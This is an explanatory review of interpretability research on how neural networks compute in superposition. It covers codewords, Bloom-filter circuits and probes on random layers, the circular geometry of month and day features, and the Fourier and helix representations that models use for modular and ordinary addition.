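To test the codewords, the researchers moved the activity that one feature produced onto the neurons of another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the largest output was then the second feature's. This shows that the network's output depends on which neurons are active. We couldn't have learned this from the tidy appearance of the weights alone.

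They then replaced all the weights with values determined by the codewords and three numbers: the weight inside a codeword, the weight outside it, and the scale of the output weights. The resulting network had 1.13 times the trained network's loss, compared with 28 times for the naive solution and 56 times for a random network.

Hand-designed codewords worked just as well, with a ratio of 1.12, as long as they shared few neurons with each other and used all neurons equally. Random codewords that weren't adjusted this way had a ratio of 1.90. So the amount of overlap between codewords matters, but which neurons a particular feature gets hardly matters.

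Even when only one feature is active, the network's output is only about 0.81 times the correct value, because smaller outputs also mean less leakage into the inactive features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a version with 1,000 features and 500 neurons. They found that its errors were again evenly spread, but they didn't check it for codewords.

This is good evidence that training can build a layer that computes in superposition. It also changes how we should read the earlier result, in which training hadn't missed a better solution, because in the sparse limit the shared code is no better than the naive solution under squared error. The higher exponents changed which solution was best, and training reached it.

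### Other tasks, other circuits

Language models minimise neither of these losses. Their loss depends on the probability they give to the correct next token (a word or word fragment). Gibson (2026) used a related loss in *Neural Networks Learn Bloom Filters*. A small network received a few tokens from a large vocabulary, each with a random strength, and had to give those tokens equal probability and all other tokens zero probability.

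A Bloom filter is a compact way to record which items are in a set. Each item has a few random positions in a list that starts as all zeros, and adding the item changes those positions to 1. An item counts as in the set if all its positions are 1. This test never misses an item that is in the set, but it can give a false positive if other items cover all the same positions.

Gibson's network learned something very similar. Each token has strong weights to a seemingly random set of neurons, and the hidden layer roughly marks which neurons belong to at least one active token. A token gets the highest score if all its neurons are marked. Occasionally this happens for a token that wasn't in the input, as in a Bloom filter. Small interference has little effect here because probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so a token that scores a few points below the highest gets almost no probability.

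Gibson can explain the false positives from the weights, but cannot yet explain why the probabilities are so nearly equal. Gibson also points out that no evidence shows language models use Bloom filters.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the all-pairs task itself. The networks typically had 100 inputs, three of them active at a time, and 1,000 neurons for 4,950 pairs. Both inputs in a given pair are active in only one of every 1,650 examples, so a network that always outputs "no" is almost always right. Newgas therefore gave the rare cases where both are active more weight in the loss.

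Training found a different circuit from the one that Hänni and colleagues had built. Every neuron reads every input with one of two weights, for example 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest. For any pair of inputs, this divides the neurons into four groups. Both weights are positive in group A and negative in group C. Only the first is positive in B₁, and only the second in B₂. If we ignore the other inputs and use a bias of 0.05, the groups respond as follows:

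| Active inputs | A | B₁ | B₂ | C | 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The combination in the last column is exactly the AND. Other active inputs add noise, but averaging over the many neurons in each group removes most of it. The circuit works only when inputs are sparse. With ten or more inputs active, the networks began to use cruder solutions, such as adding the two inputs.

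Newgas contrasts this dense circuit with Hänni and colleagues' sparse construction, in which each neuron reads few inputs. But at this size, their construction would be dense too. A neuron reads each input with probability log²m/√d, where m is the number of inputs and d is the number of neurons. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, this is 0.67 if we use natural logarithms. A clearer difference is that the trained network has negative weights, and its readout subtracts some groups of neurons from others.

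Other trained networks have come closer to the constructions. Shi and colleagues report that Adler, Shavit and Alistarh trained two-layer networks on lists of ANDs and found signs of the output-based wiring in the learned weights. In *Computation in Superposition: Two Handcrafted Models*, a network trained to recognise valid pairs of first and last names only partly used the handcrafted mechanism. Training can build circuits that share neurons, but a construction does not reliably predict which circuit training will build.

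### A readable function may not be a used one

Newgas also froze the first layer at its random starting weights and trained only the readout. The random layer already made the ANDs available, and the readout still followed a similar pattern. The two-valued weights improved the loss only by a constant factor.

Hänni and colleagues prove that this happens in general. In a layer with no biases and random weights drawn from a normal distribution, you can read "French and cooking" by taking the average activity of the neurons whose weights for the two features have the same sign and subtracting the average activity of those whose weights have opposite signs.

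If French is active without cooking, the two groups have the same average activity, so their difference is zero apart from noise. If both features are active, their weights reinforce each other in neurons where the signs match and partly cancel where they differ. With weights drawn from a standard normal distribution and no other active features, the averages after the ReLU are about 0.80 and 0.33, so dividing the difference by 0.47 gives the AND. The noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of neurons, so in a wide enough layer the same method works for every pair of features.

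A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off activation vectors, could find the ANDs in this layer even though nobody trained the layer to compute them and no later layer uses them. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain a puzzling observation by Sam Marks, who found that probes on language models could read the XOR of arbitrary pairs of features, which is true if exactly one of the two is present. They also caution against assuming that a model uses all the features that sparse autoencoders find in it.

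Marks worried that such by-products would mislead probes. A probe for French trained only on texts that don't mention cooking can't distinguish "French" from "French XOR cooking", and the two give opposite answers on texts that do. Newgas gives some reason to worry less, because in the circuit above, reading the XOR takes much larger weights than reading the feature itself. A probe with the usual penalty on large weights will therefore tend to choose the feature.

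Researchers who can read an AND from a trained layer with a probe should therefore try the same probe on a layer with random weights. If the probe works better on the trained layer, training has made the AND easier to read. Only a causal intervention, such as the codeword swap, could show that the network uses the AND.

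## How much of the geometry comes from assumptions about the data?

Researchers trained nearly all the toy networks described so far on features that occur independently of each other. Words in real text are correlated. A page that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas, and January appears with February more often than with August. If features are independent, a network gains nothing from putting particular ones next to each other, and when space is short, it does best by spreading them out. Language models instead place related features close together and arrange some sets of features in a meaningful order.

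### Clusters and circles in language models

The evidence for clustering comes from sparse autoencoders, which *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) trained on a one-layer transformer and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial language model. In both models, the directions for related features lie close together. According to Anthropic's summary of the Claude study, features for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors, the 1906 earthquake and the film *Vertigo* lie near a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and features for relationship breakups and logical inconsistencies lie near a feature for inner conflict.

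Part of this clustering may come from the autoencoder. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries of 512 and 4,096 directions and found that one direction in the smaller dictionary could correspond to several similar directions with narrower meanings in the larger one, which they called feature splitting. We can't tell from the cluster alone whether the model has many separate features packed closely together or one continuously varying feature that the autoencoder divides into as many pieces as its dictionary allows.

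In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that related concepts were arranged in order as well as close together. They grouped dictionary directions by similarity and rebuilt activation vectors using one group at a time. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. In GPT-2, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order. The days and months also formed circles in Mistral 7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters.

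One test of whether models use these circles gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give.

They then intervened on Mistral and Llama. For a prompt about Monday, for example, they moved the activation vector's position on the circle to Friday and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the model towards the answer for Friday almost as strongly as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a Friday prompt. This is good evidence that the two models take the day or month from the circle, but it doesn't show how they do the addition.

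### Does superposition already explain this?

Jake Mendel argued in 2024 that the superposition hypothesis doesn't account for order among feature directions, such as the order of the days of the week. Suppose we had a perfect list of a model's features and knew when each was active. Under the hypothesis, their directions are also nearly perpendicular, but it doesn't specify which direction each feature gets. Someone who rebuilt the activation space from this description could assign the directions at random, and the days of the week would no longer be in order. If the model's computation depends on that order, the description is missing something important. Mendel added that including the full table of directions wouldn't help, because a table that nobody understands isn't an explanation.

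One reply was that the hypothesis could include the overlap between every pair of features. But these overlaps determine the whole arrangement except for its rotation, so listing them describes the circle without explaining why the overlaps have those values. One of the researchers who had found the circles replied that they had looked at about 2,000 groups of directions from Mistral 7B, and that only the days and months were clearly interesting. Striking shapes may therefore be rare, although the search relied on two-dimensional plots of the first few principal components and could have missed some.

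Researchers also disagreed about what "linear" means. Many had assumed that features are linear, and some took this to mean that each feature has a single direction. Olah acknowledged in *What is a Linear Representation?* (2024) that earlier writing had been unclear on this point. Engels and colleagues agree that their circles are linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional flat subspace, and deny only that one direction is enough to represent a circle. This settles the terminology but doesn't explain why the months are arranged in order.

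### Two features that occur together

Correlation between features can change the best arrangement even in the earlier toy model with two features and one dimension. We can keep the activation probability p fixed and change only how often the features are active together.

| | One feature kept | Opposite pair | Aligned pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never active together | p/3 | 0 | p/3 |
| Always active together | p/3 | p/3 | p/12 |

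The opposite pair makes no errors if the features never occur together. If the features always occur together, the aligned pair has a quarter of the opposite pair's loss, however rare the features are. The aligned pair has the lower loss when the probability that one feature is active, given that the other is, exceeds 4/7. For independent features, that probability is p, so the aligned pair was better in the original model only for p above 4/7.

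Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on correlated features in 2022. Features that occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions where there was room and otherwise sat side by side, while features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. But their correlations linked features only in small sets. Prieto and colleagues point out that when the network compressed such pairs the way PCA would, it put both members at the same point, making them indistinguishable. A circle of distinct months requires a pattern in the data that runs through many features at once.

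### Real word statistics in a toy network

Prieto and colleagues kept the toy network but replaced its made-up data with text from Wikipedia. They used the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions. Each of the about 1.6 million training samples covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and records a 1 for each of the chosen words that appears there and a 0 for each that doesn't. The features are known, as in any toy model, but their correlations come from real text.

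The network compresses the 10,000 values into m numbers. Before the ReLU, its reading for word i is

|W_i|² x_i + Σ (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i,

where the sum runs over all the other words. The first term is the signal from the word itself, and the sum is interference. If words were independent, the interference would tell us nothing about whether word i was present, so the network could only try to keep it small or filter it out. With correlated words, the interference can be evidence.

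Suppose, as an extreme case, that "Beatles", "Lennon" and "McCartney" always appear together, and that the network gives all three the same direction in a single dimension, with length 1/√3. Each squared length and each overlap is then 1/3. When the words appear, the reading for "Beatles" is 1/3 from the word itself and 2/3 from interference by the other two, which adds up to the correct value of 1. But a text with only "Lennon" would wrongly produce a reading of 1/3 for all three words.

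This arrangement also needs smaller weights. The squared lengths in the example add up to 1, compared with 3 if each word had its own direction of length 1. More generally, if d features vary in only m independent ways, a linear network with m dimensions can reconstruct them exactly. The table WᵀW then leaves those m ways of varying unchanged and removes everything else, so the squared lengths on its diagonal add up to m. Using a ReLU to filter out interference requires a length of about 1 for every feature, so the squared lengths add up to about d.

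With 10,000 words and 1,000 dimensions, the squared weights sum to about 1,000 in the arrangement that uses correlations and about 10,000 in the one that doesn't. Weight decay penalises this sum, so it favours the arrangement that uses correlations. That arrangement also loses some information, because real text varies in more than 1,000 ways, but the loss is limited because a few common patterns account for much of the variation.

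### From a circle to opposite pairs to no overlap

The balance between the two arrangements depends on how many dimensions the network has. Prieto and colleagues show this by training networks of different dimensions on 12 artificial features that stand for months. For each sample, they picked a point in the year and made nearby months more likely to be active than distant ones.

| Dimensions | Arrangement in the ReLU network |
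|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | A circle, as in a linear network |
| 6 to 10 | Opposite pairs |
| 12 | Nearly perpendicular directions, with no overlap |

Opposite pairs become possible at six dimensions because the 12 months form six pairs, and each pair needs one dimension. The network pairs months that seldom occur together, so they rarely cancel each other out. A linear network can't filter out the negative interference and keeps following the main patterns in the data. At 12 dimensions, every month can have its own direction, and the circle disappears from the weights.

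The opposite pairs from the original toy model also appear with correlated data, but only over part of the range. The paper lists a single seed for these artificial data, so it is unclear how reliably training switches at six dimensions.

### Months and Beatles

In the network trained on Wikipedia with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the 12 months form a circle. PCA on the raw data gives the same circle without a network. When Prieto and colleagues trained a linear decoder to read the months from the activation vector, its R² was 0.98, so the network doesn't need the ReLU to separate the months. None of the months' directions are perpendicular.

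The Beatles example closely resembles the extreme case above. "Beatles" and the band members' surnames have R² values above 0.5 on new text, but close to zero when the network receives each word alone. Interference improved the reading of "Beatles" in 81% of the validation samples that contained it. When the surrounding words suggest the band but "Beatles" is absent, the negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false reading. The network therefore both uses correlations and filters interference for the same word.

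Related words also form clusters. These are distinct with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but weight decay makes them distinct again at 800. Even words with an R² below 0.3 end up in the right clusters, so a feature can have sensible neighbours when the network represents it poorly.

The older account of superposition still applies alongside these correlations. In a network with 800 dimensions, using an R² of 0.5 as the threshold, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. Most features that this network stored well therefore depended on filtering.

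Prieto and colleagues already knew that language models contain circles, so reproducing one is weaker evidence than predicting it would have been. But the cyclic correlations come from Wikipedia rather than from a choice they made, and a second collection of web text gave a circle for the days of the week. They also found clusters and a circle of months in a two-layer transformer, though its task was to list the words that had already appeared, whereas language models predict the next one. They didn't test their explanation on a large language model.

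They describe their setup as intentionally simple and say they have no complete mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates. They also want to extend the analysis to networks that use different weights for writing and reading, as language models can.

### Two origins of the same circle

Correlations can't explain every circle. Networks trained on modular addition also develop circles, although their training data contain each pair of numbers at most once and no number is more likely to occur with its neighbours than with other numbers. To account for this, Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which mark whether something is there, such as the word "December", from value-coding features, which carry a number, such as a longitude or the cosine of an angle. Two value-coding features that hold the sine and cosine of an angle produce a circle without superposition.

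They demonstrated this with the 1,000 largest US cities. A network received two cities and had to predict in which of eight compass directions one lay from the other. The pairings contained no information about which cities were close together, but the network needed coordinates to do the task. A linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinates in each city's vector reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing only the coordinates reduced it to 22%.

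We can therefore test where a shape comes from by checking whether the features occur together in the pattern the shape suggests. If they don't, correlations in the input can't have produced it. This test works well for the cities and for modular addition, but it can't settle where the shape for months in a language model comes from. Months have cyclic correlations in text, and a model may also need a cyclic representation for calendar arithmetic, so the shape could have both origins at once.

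GPT-2 has circles but can't answer the calendar questions, so calendar arithmetic is unlikely to be the reason it has them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B, which can answer most of the questions. Llama has the circles too, but it doesn't add by moving around them. To find the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 as ordinary numbers, gets 14, and converts this to February.

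They tested this by copying part of the activation vector between prompts at layer 18, where the addition takes place. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February. Copying from the question about August into an ordinary addition tended to make it answer 14, or sometimes 114, and it never answered with a month. At the position where the model gives its answer, a circle of months can't be found reliably until layers 22 to 25, after the addition.

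This is compatible with the earlier interventions. Engels and colleagues changed the model's representation of the month at the point where the prompt names it, and a model that reads the month from a circle can still convert it to a number before adding. In that case, the circle affects the answer because it identifies the month, and its roundness may just come from the statistics of text.

### Why symmetric statistics give circles

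Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle mathematically. They begin with word embedding models, such as word2vec, which give each word one vector and learn only from how often pairs of words appear near each other. With enough dimensions, the dot product of two words' vectors is approximately

log(P_ij / (P_i P_j)),

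where P_ij is the probability that the words appear near each other, and P_i P_j is what that probability would be if they were independent.

For months, they found that this quantity depends almost entirely on the gap between the two months. January and March are related in about the same way as June and August. Moving every month forward by one therefore leaves all the dot products the same, so the move is a rotation of the whole arrangement. Twelve such moves bring every month back to where it started, so the arrangement must consist of circles in perpendicular planes, apart from a few simpler components. The months go round once in one plane, twice in another, and so on.

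The first circle is the largest because months become less related as the gap between them grows. If the relation falls off exponentially, as it roughly does in Wikipedia, the squared radius of the circle with n turns is approximately proportional to 1/(1 + π²σ²n²), where σ is the time, in half-years, over which the relation weakens. With σ = 1, the first circle's squared radius is about 3.7 times the second's. A plot of the two strongest principal components therefore shows a circle, and with a third component the circle ripples. Years don't repeat, so they form an open, rippling curve.

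Karkada and colleagues then removed all information about how often months occur near each other. The months still formed a circle in the right order in a word embedding model with 1,000 dimensions. (The researchers left out "May" because it is ambiguous.) The model can recover the calendar from the many other words that depend on the season. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the circle, but the numbers from one to seventeen were not.

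They compared the predicted shapes with the activation vectors of large language models and found close agreement for months and years, and rougher agreement for the positions of US states. This is the best support that any of these accounts has from large models, but it concerns only the shapes. They removed the co-occurrences only for word embeddings, so we have to infer that the same statistics cause the circles in language models. Their theory also leaves out context, even though the circle of months in a language model gets clearer from layer to layer when the prompt shows that "May" is a month.

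Prieto and colleagues also trace the circle to word statistics, but the two accounts differ on what happens when a network has many dimensions. Their network only has to reproduce each word, so the circle disappears once there are enough dimensions to give the months separate directions. A word embedding model has to make its dot products match the word statistics, so its circle remains however many dimensions it has. A language model predicts words from their context, so treating related words alike is useful even when it has dimensions to spare. A circle in a language model therefore doesn't show that the model is short of dimensions.

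### Distances along a curve

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) start from the feature instead of the data. They treat a feature such as "year" as a set of values with distances between them. They assume that each value has its own point in activation space, and that the cosine similarity of nearby points falls as the distance between their values grows. They prove that lengths along the resulting curve are then proportional to distances between the values, even if the curve bends through many dimensions.

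They tested this on activation vectors from the smallest GPT-2 model, using the years of the twentieth century. The years were in almost perfect order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but they weren't evenly spaced. Recent years were further apart. They therefore tried a logarithmic scale, log(2019 − year), using 2019 because GPT-2 came out that year. On this scale, the distance from 1989 to 1999 is about 4.6 times the distance from 1900 to 1910. Distances on this scale had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the curve.

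The good fit is less impressive than it looks, because they chose the second scale after the first had failed. The theory predicts how a curve reflects a given set of distances, but not which distances a model will use. A stronger test would apply the same formula, with a different release date, to a model trained later. They also tested OpenAI's text embeddings, in which the dates of the year fitted a circular scale with a correlation of 0.97, but colours fitted only weakly. So they tested the theory on real models, but the only internal activation vectors they used came from a small one.

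Modell and colleagues conjecture that a sparse autoencoder trained on a curve will place many dictionary directions along it. This may explain feature splitting, since a larger dictionary would divide the same curve more finely without revealing any new features.

### Structure that training later removes

These accounts all describe the geometry that training eventually reaches, but the geometry can also depend on when training stops. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) starts from a conflict between the theory of neural collapse and the behavior of language models. The theory predicts that if every context in the training data has only one correct next word, contexts with different next words end up equally far apart, however similar their meanings. Long passages almost never repeat, so nearly all have only one recorded next word, yet language models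 place similar contexts close together.

Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on three artificial languages. In the simplest, each input names a shade of a colour and a variety of a shape, along with an identification number that makes it unique. The correct output is one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels don't indicate that "red circle" has more in common with "red square" than with "blue star".

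Early in training, the networks nevertheless grouped inputs by shared colour and shape. In some networks, the similarity between activation vectors correlated with the number of shared properties at close to 1. With further training, this structure faded and the labels moved towards equal spacing. The largest networks showed both stages most clearly, so a lack of space can't explain the early grouping. The other two languages, which had simple grammars, gave a similar pattern, but some grouping remained at the end.

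They also reproduced the two stages in a much simpler network without attention. For this network, they proved that the first step of training favours grouping by shared properties under certain starting conditions, and that the best final solution has equal spacing. Related inputs share words, so changing the weights for a shared word affects every input that contains it. The grouping therefore comes from the data, as in the other accounts, but it isn't part of the optimum.

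Zhao and colleagues didn't check this on a large language model. They note that their networks saw the same examples up to 10,000 times, while language models usually see most of their text only once. A language model's training may therefore end long before the structure fades. Language models also learn from short contexts, which repeat with different next words, and this repetition could keep related contexts together.

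We could separate some of these explanations by training language models of several widths on the same text and measuring the circle of months at regular intervals during training. The circle should weaken in wider models if a lack of space causes it, and with repeated training on the same text if it is a passing stage. If it weakened in neither case, that would favour the explanation from symmetric word statistics, which we could then test directly by changing those statistics before training.

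## Do structures found on synthetic tasks appear in large language models?

Small networks that learn modular addition arrange numbers in circles because they use the circles to calculate. Researchers worked out how these networks do the calculation, and have since looked for the same circles in large language models. However, word statistics can also arrange the months in a circle, even in a network that never calculates with them. Other researchers have trained small networks on letters generated by a hidden process, for which theory predicts the exact shape the activation vectors should form. The vectors in small networks matched that prediction, but researchers have only just begun to test it in language models.

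### Adding with angles

On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150. Suppose a network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle. This gives (0.50, −0.87) for 10 and (−0.87, 0.50) for 5. Two identities from school trigonometry then do the addition:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

For 10 + 5, the cosine is 0.50 × (−0.87) − (−0.87) × 0.50 = 0, and the sine is (−0.87) × (−0.87) + 0.50 × 0.50 = 1, apart from rounding. The point (0, 1) is at 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock. The network doesn't need a separate step to subtract 12, because 450 degrees and 90 degrees are the same direction.

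The network still has to score every possible answer. It can take the dot product of (0, 1) with each number's point, which gives 1 for the right answer, 3, but 0.87 for 2 and 4. A second circle, on which each hour is 150 degrees and the numbers go round five times, separates 3 from these neighbours.

| Hours from the right answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the first circle | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 |
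| Score on the second circle | 1 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −1 |
| Total | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 |

With both circles, the gap between the right answer's score and the highest wrong answer's score grows from 13% to 50% of the top score. A circle's frequency is how many times the numbers go round it, so these circles have frequencies 1 and 5.

Using more frequencies increases the right answer's lead. On a clock with 113 hours, a single frequency gives the right answer a lead of only 0.0015. With all 56 possible frequencies added together, the right answer scores 56 and every wrong one scores −0.5. This gives some intuition for why Gromov's construction, which uses every frequency, has the largest possible margin, as Morwani and colleagues proved. Gromov's neurons square their input, which supplies the products in the trigonometric identities, because (cos α + cos β)² contains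 the term 2 cos α cos β.

A few frequencies are usually enough, though, to give the right answer a reasonable lead. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proves that the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hours. By its formula, four random frequencies on a 113-hour clock have at least an even chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than 10% of the top score. A clock with ten times as many hours needs six. The number of frequencies that trained networks learned also grew logarithmically, so they reach a good solution of the same kind as the best one, but not the best.

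### What a small transformer learned

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums on a clock with 113 hours. The model quickly memorised these sums, but got most of the others right only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

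Nanda and colleagues then examined the network's internals. The vectors it assigned to the numbers consisted almost entirely of waves of six frequencies, and the later layers used five of these. The final weights read ten directions from the neurons, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along one of these directions, the neurons' combined activity was close to 44.6 cos α cos β − 43.6 sin α sin β, where α and β are the angles of the two inputs. This is very nearly a multiple of cos(α + β), which equals cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

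They also found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output scores increased the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that equal probabilities for all 113 answers would give. So the network depends on these waves and almost nothing else. Prieto and colleagues later got a similar result with their own network, which was 94% accurate with only the sines and cosines in its number vectors and 3% accurate without them.

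Training doesn't find this solution under all conditions. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised consistently across seeds, but only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation. The waves grew gradually while accuracy on new sums was still low. Accuracy rose suddenly later, as weight decay removed what the network had memorised.

The code also appears when the task changes considerably. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found periodic features and the same identities in a network that receives pictures of numbers and generates a picture of the answer. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that modular multiplication is only an apparent exception. Networks that learned it seemed to use every frequency because of the wrong choice of coordinates.

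For example, on a clock with seven hours, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, we can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3⁶. The powers repeat every six steps, so 3⁶ equals 3⁰, or 1, which is the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent, the network's vectors contained only a few waves. Anyone looking only at the usual order would have concluded that the network used a different and messier method.

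*Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) gives a more general explanation. It argues that once a network has learned that the order and grouping of the numbers don't matter, the vectors it uses for the numbers must lie on a closed helix. But the proof starts by placing the numbers on a line whose ends join, so it assumes part of the circle it is meant to explain.

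### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change in architecture can alter how a network uses the circle. They compared an ordinary one-layer transformer with a version whose attention always weighted both inputs equally. Both learned circles for a 59-hour clock. The ordinary transformer appeared to multiply cosines and sines as described above, a method they call the Clock algorithm.

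The network with constant attention used the Pizza algorithm, which begins by averaging the two points. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 5 is (−0.18, −0.18), at 225 degrees. Doubling this angle gives 450 degrees, or 3 o'clock. The midpoint of 1 and 2 is at 45 degrees, which also doubles to 3 o'clock. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line the midpoint is on. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLUs easily compute, because |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t.

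The Pizza algorithm is easy to recognise because it works less well when the two inputs are far apart on the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 5 is 0.26 from the centre, compared with 0.97 for 1 and 2, so the network's scores favour the correct answer less strongly for the first sum. If the numbers are opposite each other, such as 1 and 7, the midpoint is at the centre and gives no information about the sum. In the constant-attention network, the scores did depend on the distance between the inputs. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores, and the Clock formula about 75%. The network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three, since pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

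They then varied the strength of attention between these two extremes and found a clear transition from Pizza to Clock. Wider networks needed stronger attention to make the switch. Many networks learned neither. Among transformers that solved the task, only 34% of those with one layer had circular number vectors, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The test required each of the four main components to follow a single wave almost exactly. A network that mixed two waves in one component would fail, so these figures probably understate how often networks use waves.

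Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two algorithms are really one. They looked at what each neuron receives before its ReLU, which is roughly

cos(α + φ) + cos(β + ψ),

where φ and ψ are shifts that the network learns. If φ equals ψ for each neuron, the neurons that share a frequency depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle. This is the first step of the Pizza algorithm. If the shifts are unrelated, the neurons keep four separate numbers, which form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Neither case produces the Clock's circle, because nothing has multiplied the inputs yet.

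Across hundreds of trained networks, the shifts were nearly equal whether or not attention was constant. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also examined two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the two algorithms. In both, two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variation within a frequency, and the points filled a disc. Only networks that received the two number vectors side by side formed a torus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

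This is good evidence that the neurons receive nearly the same input in both architectures. But the networks still differ. On a measure where 1 means that the scores don't depend on the distance between the inputs, Zhong and colleagues' two examples had values of 0.85 and 0.17. So whether they share an algorithm depends partly on how much detail we include in the description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* uses a very general description, in which each neuron responds to a set of answers that are close together on its own circle, and only the right answer belongs to all the sets. This description fits every network the researchers examined, but it leaves out the step where the Clock and Pizza accounts differ.

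### Waves in language models

A language model could in principle represent numbers as points on a line, since ordinary addition doesn't wrap around. But the last digit of a sum returns to 0 after 9, like the hour on a ten-hour clock.

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, to add numbers up to 260. It got 99.7% of new sums right. Its scores for the possible answers consisted largely of waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, plus some much longer ones. The period is the distance between peaks, so a wave with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. For 15 + 93, the long waves give higher scores to numbers near 108, and the short ones separate 108 from its neighbours.

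To test this, Zhou and colleagues removed either the long or the short waves, with a dividing line at a period of about 10. They did this separately for the attention layers and for the MLP layers, which contain the neurons. The model's accuracy was then:

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

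This is a strong intervention because the same filter does serious damage in one type of layer and almost none in the other, so removing too much can't explain the damage. The errors also fit the explanation. Without long waves in the MLP layers, the model was off by amounts like 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in the attention layers, it was off by less than 6.

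The waves came from pretraining, the earlier training on general text. GPT-2-XL trained from scratch on addition alone reached 94.4% accuracy but showed no sign of the short waves, and its wrong answers were often off by one. The smallest GPT-2 reached only 54% when trained from scratch, but 100% on all five seeds when given fixed number vectors copied from a pretrained model. The pretrained vectors therefore help a lot, but this is weaker evidence that the waves in them are the reason, because the vectors also contain other information, such as the size of each number.

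Toy networks develop their waves to do modular addition. GPT-2's number vectors already contained waves before the model was trained on addition, and the periods of those waves fit decimal notation. The frequencies in toy networks vary from one trained network to the next and have no connection to decimal notation. The toy model therefore gave researchers good reason to look for waves in language models, but it doesn't explain which waves those models have or how they get them.

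The evidence is weaker for models that Zhou and colleagues didn't train on addition. In GPT-J and Phi-2, which saw only four examples in the prompt, the scores again contained a few dominant waves, but the researchers don't report the filtering test for these models. For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, they could only look at the answers. Every error was a multiple of 10, which would happen if the short waves worked and the long ones failed, but also if the model handled each digit separately. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites evidence of separate digit processing, in which different groups of neurons handle different decimal positions.

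### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B without further training. They found that a number's activation vector is close to a combination of a line and four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line and a circle combine to make a helix. For example, 27, 37 and 47 are at the same point on the circle with period 10 but have different positions along the line.

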